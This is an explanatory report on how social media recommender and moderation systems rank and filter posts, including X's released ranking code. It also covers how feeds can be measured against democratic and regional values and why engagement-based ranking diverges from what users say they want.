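# Aligning Recommender and Content Moderation Systems with Democratic and Regional Values

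## How do ranking and moderation systems decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site or the stories in a news app. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. Content moderation enforces rules on what people upload by removing, labelling or restricting it, or by making it harder to find. Together, they determine which uploaded posts each person has a chance of seeing.

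*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes social media feeds as choosing items largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Democracies and regions have commitments, in law or in shared norms, to fair elections, plural debate, civil disagreement and the survival of local languages and culture. Predicted engagement doesn't measure any of these. Whether anyone can bring feeds closer to these commitments depends first on how ranking and moderation systems work, and on which design choices somebody could make differently.

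### From upload to screen

Suppose a resident posts a summary of her local council's latest report. As she uploads it, classifiers check it against the platform's rules. These are programs that estimate how likely a post is to belong to a category such as spam or violent threats. If the post passes, it goes into a store of recent posts, and nothing more happens until another user opens the app.

The system then runs a quick, rough search for candidate posts, because scoring every post for every visit would take far too long. The resulting pool contains recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. A post outside the pool cannot appear, even if it would have scored well. On X (formerly Twitter), the pool held roughly 1,500 posts in 2023, about half of them from followed accounts, according to *Why Does Misinformation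 Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026).

Filters remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model then uses the user's history to estimate separate probabilities that the user will like, reply to, share or report each remaining post. The system combines these probabilities into one score per post, adjusts the scores, sorts the posts and keeps the top few dozen. Finally, it removes anything the rules forbid and inserts advertisements. The system does this separately for each user, so the council summary may appear third in one neighbour's feed and not at all in another's.

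### The score

The standard formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

S is the score of one post for one user at one moment, and k is the number of actions the model predicts. Each p is the probability that the user will take a particular action if the post appears in the feed. Each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Weights are positive for actions the platform wants more of and negative for actions such as reporting or blocking.

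Li and Gao distinguish estimating the probability of each reaction from setting its weight. The estimates are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. Data can show how a given weight affects usage, but counting a reply as ten likes is still the platform's decision.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A is the council summary, and Post B is an insult aimed at a rival party.

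| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.48 |

Post A, the council summary, scores 0.10 for likes and 0.10 for replies, for a total of 0.20. Post B, the insult, scores 0.08 for likes and 0.50 for replies but loses 0.10 for the risk of a report, for a total of 0.48. The insult ranks first because of its reply score, even though this user is more likely to like the council summary and would never report it. The formula counts a reply that thanks the author the same as one that returns the insult.

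Now leave every probability alone and lower only the weight of a reply. At a weight of 3 the two posts tie at 0.13, and below 3 the council summary comes first. The user has not changed and neither have the posts. (Why weights chosen for engagement tend to favour posts like B is a separate question, taken up later.)

Because the formula is additive, one kind of reaction can always substitute for another at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. In the example, one extra percentage point of reply probability raises rank as much as ten extra points of like probability. A platform that wanted to make some reaction indispensable, so that no number of likes could make up for its absence, would need a different formula, not just different weights.

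### Thresholds, and what happens above them

A moderation classifier also produces a probability, in this case that a post breaks a given rule. The platform decides how to act on that probability by setting a threshold and an action, such as removing any post that scores 0.9 or higher.

Where to put the threshold is a trade between two errors. Imagine 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 really do break the rule. With the threshold at 0.9 the classifier might catch 600 of them and wrongly flag 100 innocent posts. With the threshold at 0.6 it might catch 900 and wrongly flag 2,000. Catching 300 more violations has then cost 1,900 more mistakes. For a credible threat of violence many people would accept that price, and for rudeness few would. The classifier cannot settle the question, since it depends on how bad each error is. (Nor do classifiers err at the same rate in every language, which complicates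 any single worldwide threshold.)

A platform can set several thresholds for one rule, each triggering a different response. Removal takes the post down for everybody. Labelling leaves it up with a notice or behind a warning screen that the reader can tap through. Human review sends it to a person, who decides what to do after weighing context, such as whether a slur is an attack or a quotation. People are slower and more expensive than software, so it makes sense to send them the posts with mid-range scores, where the classifier is least certain.

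Demotion leaves a post on the service but lowers its rank, so fewer people see it. The author and anyone who visits the author's page can still find it. Demotion is the hardest moderation response to notice from outside, because a demoted post looks the same to its author as an unpopular one.

### Demotion as ranking

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) largely set moderation aside and examine what a recommender selects after ineligible items are removed. Separating moderation from ranking in this way is reasonable for removal, but it doesn't fit demotion, which keeps items eligible but ranks them lower.

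The simplest way to demote a post is to multiply its score by a number below 1. Multiplying Post B's score of 0.48 by 0.4 lowers it to 0.192, just under Post A's 0.20, so the moderation decision reorders the feed through the ranking formula. How far a post falls depends on the scores of the other candidates. If they all score 0.10, Post B stays at the top despite the demotion, but if many score above 0.192, it may drop out of sight.

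Platforms also multiply ranking scores for reasons unrelated to their rules. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced posts through the code that X released in 2025. It found that a reply from an account the viewer does not follow loses a quarter of its score for being a reply, then a quarter of the remainder for coming from an account the viewer does not follow, which leaves 56.25% of the original score. In the 2023 code, paying for a blue checkmark multiplied an author's scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. Those explicit boosts no longer run, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and its effect cannot be determined from the code.

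The audit also found moderation labels inside the ranker. In the 2025 code, X's large language model, Grok, can attach labels such as "spam" or "low quality" to each post. This layer is off by default in the released code, and its live setting is unknown. When it is on, Grok's labels feed into four filters that remove candidate posts, a multiplier that changes scores, and the ranking model. The ranker also gives predicted user reports a negative weight, which can lower a post's rank without any finding that it broke a rule.

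### The feedback loop

The ranking model learns from records of what people did with the posts they saw. They saw those posts because an earlier version of the model had scored them highly.

In the example of A and B, the insult ranks first, a few users reply, and the platform logs the replies. The council summary ranks fortieth, where hardly anyone scrolls, so its log is almost empty. This doesn't mean that people disliked the post. When engineers train the next model on these records, the data contain plenty of evidence about how users react to insults and very little about how they would have reacted to council reports. If the next model also ranks such reports low, the gap persists.

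X's feed can also adapt without retraining. The model takes the user's recent actions as input, so a reply in the morning can change the feed that afternoon. Negative reactions count too. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* warns businesses that mutes and reports train the model to suppress their posts permanently, but no one can establish this from the code, because it was released without its training data.

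The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some posts the model has little data on in order to collect more. Exploration takes a few slots from posts with higher predicted engagement, and platforms tend to limit it.

### What X published in 2026, and what it withheld

X is the only major social network that has released parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. This makes it the best available example of a live system, but other platforms may differ in ways outsiders cannot check.

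The current system dates from January 2026. On 10 January, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the code within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described the first version to Engadget as "redacted", and TechBriefly's *New X algorithm uses Grok-like model to predict user engagement* (2026) reported that it contained neither the trained model nor any information about the training data. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged it less transparent than it appeared. He noted that earlier code had openly shown preferences for Musk's own posts, whereas a trained model now selects posts.

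X (2026) describes its recommendation pipeline in the documentation issued with its 15 May update. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. A second component, Phoenix, finds posts from other accounts by turning the user and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Phoenix also ranks posts, using a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) adapted from the published code of Grok-1. The model predicts fifteen user actions. Eleven are favourable or neutral, including likes, replies, reposts, follows and time spent looking, and four are hostile ("not interested", mute, block and report). A post's raw score does not depend on the other candidates. The system then combines the predictions into a weighted sum, lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors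 and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. After the top posts are selected, a visibility filter removes spam, violence and gore.

The May documentation gave the formula without the weights. X published the weights on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The most detailed reading of the code is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned article whose author went through it with AI help. It lists about sixty predictions, compared with fifteen in the May documentation, and gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The article's figures need checking, but other sources support two of them. Li and Gao also put the August reply weight at 5.0, down from 13.5 in 2023, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование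 ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also reported that copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like.

In Twitter's ranking system, a reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and counts as much as ten now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had warned that platforms adjust these weights often, so readers should treat any published set as a snapshot.

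As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula uses the probabilities that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not counts of past likes and reports. The probability of a report is normally tiny, so it needs a large weight, here −234, to have any effect. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, mistakes these probabilities for counts. X's three weights would reverse the ranking in the invented example, with the council summary scoring 0.10 and the insult about −0.18. But this assumes a 0.002 chance of a report, which is probably too high. Below roughly 0.0008, the insult would rank first again.

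X's documentation describes a system free of "every single hand-engineered feature" and of most rules of thumb. That may be true of the model's inputs. The August code, as the same article reads it, still has a good many hand-set numbers downstream of the model:

- Posts with negative totals are squeezed into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps them below everything else.
- An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%.
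- Posts from strangers keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from followed accounts.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to around the fifteenth place, which is X's ration of exploration.

Fifty posts pass this stage and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that the visibility rules drop. Those rules can allow a post, hide it behind a warning or drop it, and they skip 26 checks when the reader follows the author. They are stricter for accounts the reader doesn't follow because a spam classifier tuned to catch nearly all spam will also flag many innocent posts, and these mistakes do less harm when the post is an unrequested recommendation than when the reader chose to follow its author. One filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazil's electoral law for the 2026 elections, but treats posts from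 followed accounts differently.

The August release still omits parts of both the ranking and moderation systems. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, says these include the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the way X builds each user's action history, the advertising auction, the instructions given to Grox (X's service for classifying content) and several severity cutoffs, which the files replace with a placeholder value of 9.99. If the guide is right, outsiders can see how much a reply counts but not how severe a post must seem before X hides it. In May, X had released a small trained version of Phoenix, which is enough to run the pipeline but not to reproduce anyone's actual feed. As Bekavac and Mayer point out about code releases generally, outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

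On the day of the August release, X was also testing a narrower tool for individual users, as Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their …*. The tool is meant to show people whether their posts have been "shadowbanned", the popular word for undisclosed demotion. Anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of the labels X applied to their account or posts over the last calendar month.

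## Which democratic and regional values are at stake, and can a feed be measured against them?

"Democracy" is too vague to replace engagement as the goal of a feed, because theories of democracy disagree about what citizens need to read. Countries also differ in the rights they protect, the languages they support and the speech they tolerate. Researchers can measure a feed against some of these values, but only after somebody has decided what a good feed would contain.

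### Four models of a democratic news feed

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) uses theories of democracy to describe four kinds of news recommender, based on different ideas of a citizen's role.

In the liberal model, a citizen's main political act is voting, and between elections people may read what they like. The feed should match their interests, let them choose how it ranks items, and respect their privacy. A feed full of cat videos is acceptable if people chose it freely and can still find the main political issues, especially before an election. Popular opinions may get more space than unpopular ones, as long as nobody deliberately excludes an opinion.

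The participatory model assumes that citizens take an active part in politics, so editors have to decide what people ought to know. A feed built on this model represents the main political viewpoints in proportion to their place in society, adds background material and may use an emotional tone to get people involved. It would also show some political news to a reader who looks only at sport.

In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by comparing them with other people's. A feed built on this model has a calm tone and gives equal space to competing views, regardless of their popularity, and to content about different ethnic, linguistic and national groups. Personalization can still help, because a system can use a reader's known views to find arguments that are new to her.

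The critical model, which Helberger only sketches, gives prominence to minority and marginalized voices, including angry and provocative ones. Helberger thinks it unlikely to develop under normal market conditions.

These models would rank the council summary and the insult from the earlier example differently. A liberal feed could put either one first, depending on the reader. A participatory feed would raise the summary because residents should know what their council is doing. A deliberative feed would lower the insult for its tone, while a critical feed might keep it if its author spoke for people who are rarely heard.

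The models also differ on filter bubbles, feeds that show people only what they already agree with. Under the deliberative model, these are a clear failure. Under the liberal model, a narrow feed can help experts deepen their knowledge, and under the participatory and critical models it can give marginalized people a place to find allies before they speak in public. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for judging a feed.

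Four models may also be too few. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders draws mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism. Agonists see conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of politics, so for them a calmer feed isn't necessarily more democratic.

### Hostility towards the other side

Experiments on feeds often measure how people feel about their political opponents, which is narrower than any of these models. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2025) defines affective polarization as the tendency to evaluate members of one's own party positively and members of the other party negatively.

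Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question with answers from 0 to 100 degrees. Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* reproduces the wording used by the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey: ratings above 50 mean warm and favourable feelings, ratings below 50 mean unfavourable feelings, and 50 means neither. Researchers subtract a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, so someone who gives 75 to her own party and 30 to the other has a gap of 45 degrees. These values are realistic. After the 2024 US election, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 and Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3, according to the *Election 2024 Report*.

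In countries with many parties, researchers often subtract the average rating of all the other parties from a person's rating of their own. *Different Standards* instead asks people whether they agree with statements that don't mention parties, such as "There are people I have come to dislike for their views."

A known flaw of the thermometer is that researchers can't be sure whom respondents have in mind when they rate a party. Campos and Federico cite a 2019 experiment by James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky, in which people felt warmer towards the other party's voters than towards the party or its politicians. A large gap in party ratings may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary people dislike each other.

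The larger dispute is over whether the gap matters for democracy. Some fear that people who detest the other party will break the rules to keep it out of power. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) call such ideas almost entirely speculative. Across five experiments with 12,341 participants, they reversed the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization. In one manipulation, described in *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, participants played a money-sharing game with an unusually generous partner who supposedly belonged to the other party, and they came to like that party more. The experiments shifted attitudes towards personal dealings with opponents, but Broockman and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes.

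Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*. The interventions they tested reduced hostility, but none significantly reduced support for anti-democratic acts or political violence, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab.

Campos and Federico reply that the thermometer combines attitudes that relate differently to support for democratic norms. Their nine-question scale separates othering (seeing the parties as fundamentally different kinds of people), aversion (disliking and avoiding opponents) and moralization (treating one's party as an expression of basic moral values). Aversion was by far the most consistent predictor of anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for a candidate who would ignore court rulings. Moralization sometimes went with more support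 for democratic norms. When the analysis included the new scale, a wider thermometer gap went with less support for several anti-democratic positions, but with more support for an anti-democratic candidate from one's own party.

These are correlations from surveys, so they don't show that reducing aversion would protect democracy. The experiments are better evidence about cause, and they give little reason to expect that a feed that narrows the thermometer gap will make people more willing to accept losing an election. A feed that makes people less hostile to their neighbours may still be worth having, even if it doesn't protect democracy.

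### Three kinds of regional value

A regional value is one that a country, bloc or cultural community has adopted in law, public policy or shared norms. Personal values, such as those in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, differ because a person can hold them without any institution adopting them. Regional values include constitutional rights, such as free expression; cultural and linguistic goals, such as keeping a minority language in public use, which some countries back with local-content laws; and norms about which speech is threatening or degrading. A platform that treats all of these as "local preferences" will have problems, because they conflict with one another and with what most users want.

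Constitutional rights exist partly to restrain majorities. *It's Not Just Trump* found that Americans of both parties support violations of liberal democratic norms more when their own president is in office. If a platform polled its users on how prominently to show court rulings against the president, the answer could change with every election, even though the constitutional limits on the president had stayed the same.

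Language goals can conflict with both majority taste and individual choice. In a region where one person in ten speaks a minority language, a proportional feed would carry one item in ten in that language, while equal treatment of the two language groups, as in Helberger's deliberative model, would mean five in ten. Most readers could not read those five items and would skip them, so a ranking model trained on their behaviour would drop them. A government could reasonably want the items shown anyway, but a reader could just as reasonably object that she should decide what she reads.

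Norms about harmful speech can conflict with constitutional rights. Stray and colleagues note that if users can say anything they want, other users may feel threatened. The conflict is sharper when the speaker belongs to a minority. For example, most people in a region might find a protest against their national holiday offensive and want it demoted, while the constitution protects the protesters' right to speak. A moderator who followed local norms would then help the majority silence the protesters.

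The ranking of values also depends on who is asked. For *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT asked groups with a stake in recommender systems to rank values from a list of 31. Business participants emphasized efficiency and the organization's goals, while outside participants emphasized well-being and effects on society. Developers leaned towards values they could turn into measurable requirements, which is risky because a value that is easy to measure may be built into the system ahead of a more important one that is harder to measure.

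### Comparing a feed with a target

The older way to measure diversity is by how much the items in a list differ from one another. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity and distinguishes it from normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as including more voices. A list of articles about ten unrelated hobbies is descriptively diverse but may not serve any democratic goal.

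Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, proposed five normative metrics based on Helberger's models. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, then put them on a common scale from 0 to 1. Each metric compares the mix of content in a feed with the mix somewhere else:

- Calibration compares the feed's topics and reading difficulty with the user's reading history.
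- Fragmentation compares the news events in one user's feed with those in another's.
- Activation compares the strength of emotion in the feed with that in all the available articles.
- Representation compares the mix of viewpoints, such as mentions of political parties, with the mix in the available articles.
- Alternative Voices does the same for the share of people from minority groups.

A high score means a large difference, which may be good or bad. Under the liberal model, the aim is a low Calibration score, and high Fragmentation is acceptable. Under the deliberative model, the aims are low Fragmentation, low Activation and equal space for viewpoints.

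The calculation uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Q is the mix in the feed, P is the mix to compare it with, and M is their average. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution, with H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

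If 80% of party mentions in a feed go to Party A and 20% to Party B, the average of that mix and an even split is 65/35. The entropies are 0.934 bits for the average, 1 for the even split and 0.722 for the feed. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus half of each of the other two, or 0.934 − 0.5 − 0.361, which is about 0.073 bits. RADio reports the square root, here 0.27, because it is a true distance, unlike the raw divergence.

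Now suppose that this user's own reading history is also 80/20, and that the articles available that day mention the two parties 60/40. The same feed is then at a different distance from each model's ideal:

| Model | Target mix (A/B) | Divergence in bits | RADio-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal: match the user | 80/20 | 0 | 0 |
| Participatory: match the available articles | 60/40 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
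| Deliberative: equal shares | 50/50 | 0.073 | 0.27 |
| Critical: reverse the usual shares | 40/60 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

The feed does perfectly on the liberal test and worst on the critical one. RADio sets no thresholds, so it is up to the news organization to decide whether 0.27 fails the deliberative test.

Position matters too, since readers see the top of a list more often than the bottom. RADio gives the first item a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. For example, a feed might have four articles that mention only Party A and one that mentions only Party B. If the Party B article comes last, its weighted share is 9% and the feed scores 0.40 against an even split. If it comes first, its share is 44% and the score drops to 0.05.

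*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, tested the metrics on a public dataset from Microsoft's MSN News. Four recommenders trained to predict clicks scored between 0.12 and 0.14 on Representation, while a random selection scored 0.26. The critical model's target is a high score, so the random selection did best by that standard. The paper rejects the conclusion that random selection would therefore suit a critical news organization.

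A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not in which direction. Suppose 10% of the people quoted in the available articles belong to minority groups. A feed that quotes no one from these groups scores about 0.23 on Alternative Voices, and a feed that triples their share to 30% scores about 0.22. If a high score is the aim, the feed that excludes minorities does slightly better. Anyone using the metric for this purpose also has to check whether the minority share rose or fell.

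The labels are even weaker. Counting mentions of a party cannot distinguish an article that supports it from one that attacks it. In the MSN test, software treated a named person as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues admit is far too simple. Results also change with the level of detail in the topic labels, as average Calibration scores were around 0.6 with broad topics and around 0.8 with narrower ones. Scores may also agree across papers because of shared errors. KInIT's study of five publications on recommenders with several objectives showed how reused evaluation code can carry errors from one paper to the next.

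### What public broadcasters have tried

Public broadcasters have a stronger reason than most companies to attempt this, because the law may require them to offer a broad range of content. *Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) describes a German public broadcaster that began building a video-on-demand site centred on a recommender. Poechhacker joined the project as an active member in early 2016, so the book is an insider's account.

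The broadcaster had a constitutional duty to distribute a broad range of information about political, social and cultural events. Standard recommenders select items by similarity, which Poechhacker calls the exact opposite. That fairly describes the usual techniques, but Helberger's deliberative recommender shows that personalization can work differently.

Poechhacker found that the staff had to deal with the algorithm as three different things at once. For the engineers it was a general technique from computer science, and they had to restate the broadcaster's problem in a form the technique could solve. For the organization it was something to fit into existing structures and infrastructure, which the team tried to do with two different recommender techniques. It was also a legal and political problem, because a system that worked technically could still fall short of the broadcaster's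 duty. The project had to reconcile all three. A metric like RADio's would have helped with the legal and political problem, but the staff would still have had to work out which kind of breadth the constitution required and how to fit the system into the organization.

The broadcasters' statements suggest they were short of such metrics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues quote staff at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, who wrote that they needed "to devise appropriate metrics" for the quality criteria and values in their editorial guidelines. Staff at ZDF, a German public broadcaster, wrote that evaluating public values was more complex than applying the usual machine-learning measures. The BBC had at least tried to find out what its audience cared about, through a large user-research project that Stray and colleagues drew on for their own list of values.

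### Changing what enters the pool

Reordering the items a system has already gathered can't balance a feed if nearly all of them share one viewpoint. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025, presented at a conference in June 2026), Hardy, Padó and colleagues intervene earlier, when the system gathers its candidates.

Aspect-Aware Candidate Generation (A2CG) describes each article by its content, topic, sentiment, political leaning and frame (the angle from which it treats an issue, such as economics or morality). It converts each aspect into a code. A model then uses the codes of the articles a user has read to predict the codes of the next article the user is likely to read, and the system searches for articles that match.

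Before the search, A2CG can flip some of the aspects, which are lists of numbers, by multiplying them by −1. This points the search away from what the model predicted. If the model predicts that a user wants a left-leaning article about taxes, A2CG can keep the topic and flip the leaning. An operator sets how many aspects to flip and how often, and can change either setting without retraining the model.

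Hardy and colleagues tested this on the MSN data. They scored the candidates from 0 to 1 by how closely their RADio values matched the targets for each of Helberger's models. The two comparison methods in the table are much simpler. One searches for articles close to the average of a user's reading history. The other sorts all articles into 50 clusters and picks one at random from each.

| Model | A2CG setting | A2CG score | Simpler method's score |
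|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Flip 3 aspects, 25% of the time | 0.579 | 0.604 (history average) |
| Participatory | Flip 4 aspects every time | 0.615 | 0.760 (random from clusters) |
| Deliberative | Flip 4 aspects every time | 0.561 | 0.869 (random from clusters) |
| Critical | Flip all 5 aspects every time | 0.549 | 0.570 (history average) |

A simpler method beats A2CG in every row. Hardy and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that A2CG is valuable because it gives control, since one system can move between models of democracy while each simpler method has a fixed bias. That is an advantage, but the range looks modest, as going from the liberal setting to the participatory one lowers the liberal score only from 0.579 to 0.522.

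Oddly, the history average, which gives people more of what they have read, scores highest on the critical model. Hardy and colleagues suggest that averaging produces articles generic enough to challenge dominant narratives. A simpler explanation may be that distance in any direction scores well on the critical targets.

The effect on individual readers is easier to interpret. For one group who read mostly non-political news, flipping four aspects raised the share of neutral political articles from 15% to 49%, left-leaning articles from 2% to 5%, and right-leaning articles from 1% to 4%. These readers would see much more politics but only slightly more partisan argument, which might please a supporter of the participatory model more than an agonist.

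These results come from offline tests on one dataset, so they don't show whether real readers would open the articles. The software that labelled political leaning and frames also makes a fair number of mistakes, with F1 scores of 0.76 for leaning and 0.68 for frames, where 1 is perfect. If it mislabels one side's articles more often than the other's, the system could favour one side even though it is meant to balance them. Hardy and colleagues also warn that a malicious operator could use the same controls to fill the pool with a single perspective.

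## Why does ranking for engagement drift away from those values?

The most common explanation starts from the way platforms earn money:

1. Most social media platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when they hold more attention.
2. To hold attention, they predict how each user will behave and rank posts by those predictions.
3. People's behaviour often differs from what they say they want to see.
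4. Hostile and sensational posts draw more of the behaviour that the ranking counts.
5. The ranking therefore favours such posts, whether or not anyone at the company wants it to.

The evidence for these steps is strongest for political posts and weakest for the idea that platforms care only about engagement.

### How attention becomes money

Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in 2020 revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes the business model as getting users to view or click on as many advertisements as possible.

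The link between a single post and revenue is less direct than this suggests. In their work on human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues point out that platforms often use separate systems, with different objectives, to choose posts and advertisements. A platform can also earn more from the same attention by showing more advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, treats the advertising load as a price that users pay in attention.

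The little evidence available suggests that advertisers punish platforms only briefly for hostile content. If they did so reliably, the argument that platforms profit from promoting it would fail. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has called it "deeply illogical" to think that the company promotes anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry posts (quoted in a Washington Post report from Poland in Stars and Stripes, 2021). But Twitter's average price per thousand advertising views recovered after a sharp fall, according to *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). It fell from $1.75 in 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company and many advertisers raised concerns, to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and many other things affect the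 price.

### From attention to predicted behaviour

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms rely on predicted engagement because a goal such as keeping people entertained is too vague for a computer to use when choosing which post to show next.

The predictions do contain information about what interests people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. On Twitter, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform in which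 replacing personalized posts with random ones cut time spent by 35% over a month.

"Maximizing engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the predictions in the ranking formula, the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a change launches, the goals teams pursue over six to twelve months, and company-wide targets such as daily users. A company may want people to stay for years and still approve changes based on two weeks of clicks.

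Workshop participants also said that active behaviour, such as writing a long comment, tends to matter more than passive behaviour for keeping users. That gives platforms a commercial reason to weight replies above likes, and this weighting put the insult above the council summary in the earlier example.

### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, and stated preferences, which they give when asked what they want. Economists usually trust choices more, since survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. If the two agreed, ranking by engagement would give people what they want.

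Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group (the side its author opposed).

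Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people. The table shows the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological set.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
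| Hostility towards an out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row matters most for the argument. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so their behaviour was a weak but usable guide to what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. The ranking also made readers a little happier overall (+0.12 SD), so anger was only part of what it promoted.

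The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a row differs from scrolling through a feed. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets. This makes it less likely that the readers saw anger that wasn't there, although language models also have biases.

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed by sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers (yes, indifferent or no) and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's selection. In Helberger's terms, the feed would satisfy the liberal model, since readers get what they choose, but do badly on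 the deliberative one.

The trade-off between reducing hostility and showing readers the other side may not be inevitable. Most of the tweets came from a pool too small to contain many civil posts by opponents, and about half of that pool had already passed through Twitter's ranking. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more posts from their own side.

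In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between users' values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, while the correlation with the values that X's ranking amplified was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to favour posts that matched them less.

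Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with people's values (between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies barely did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to disagree. X gives replies a large weight, so someone who angrily corrects a post can be shown more posts like it.

This loop is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether it causes the mismatch. Their data include only 961 likes, reposts and replies by participants, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. A formula that doesn't use party can therefore serve one party's supporters worse than the other's.

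### Does hostility hold attention?

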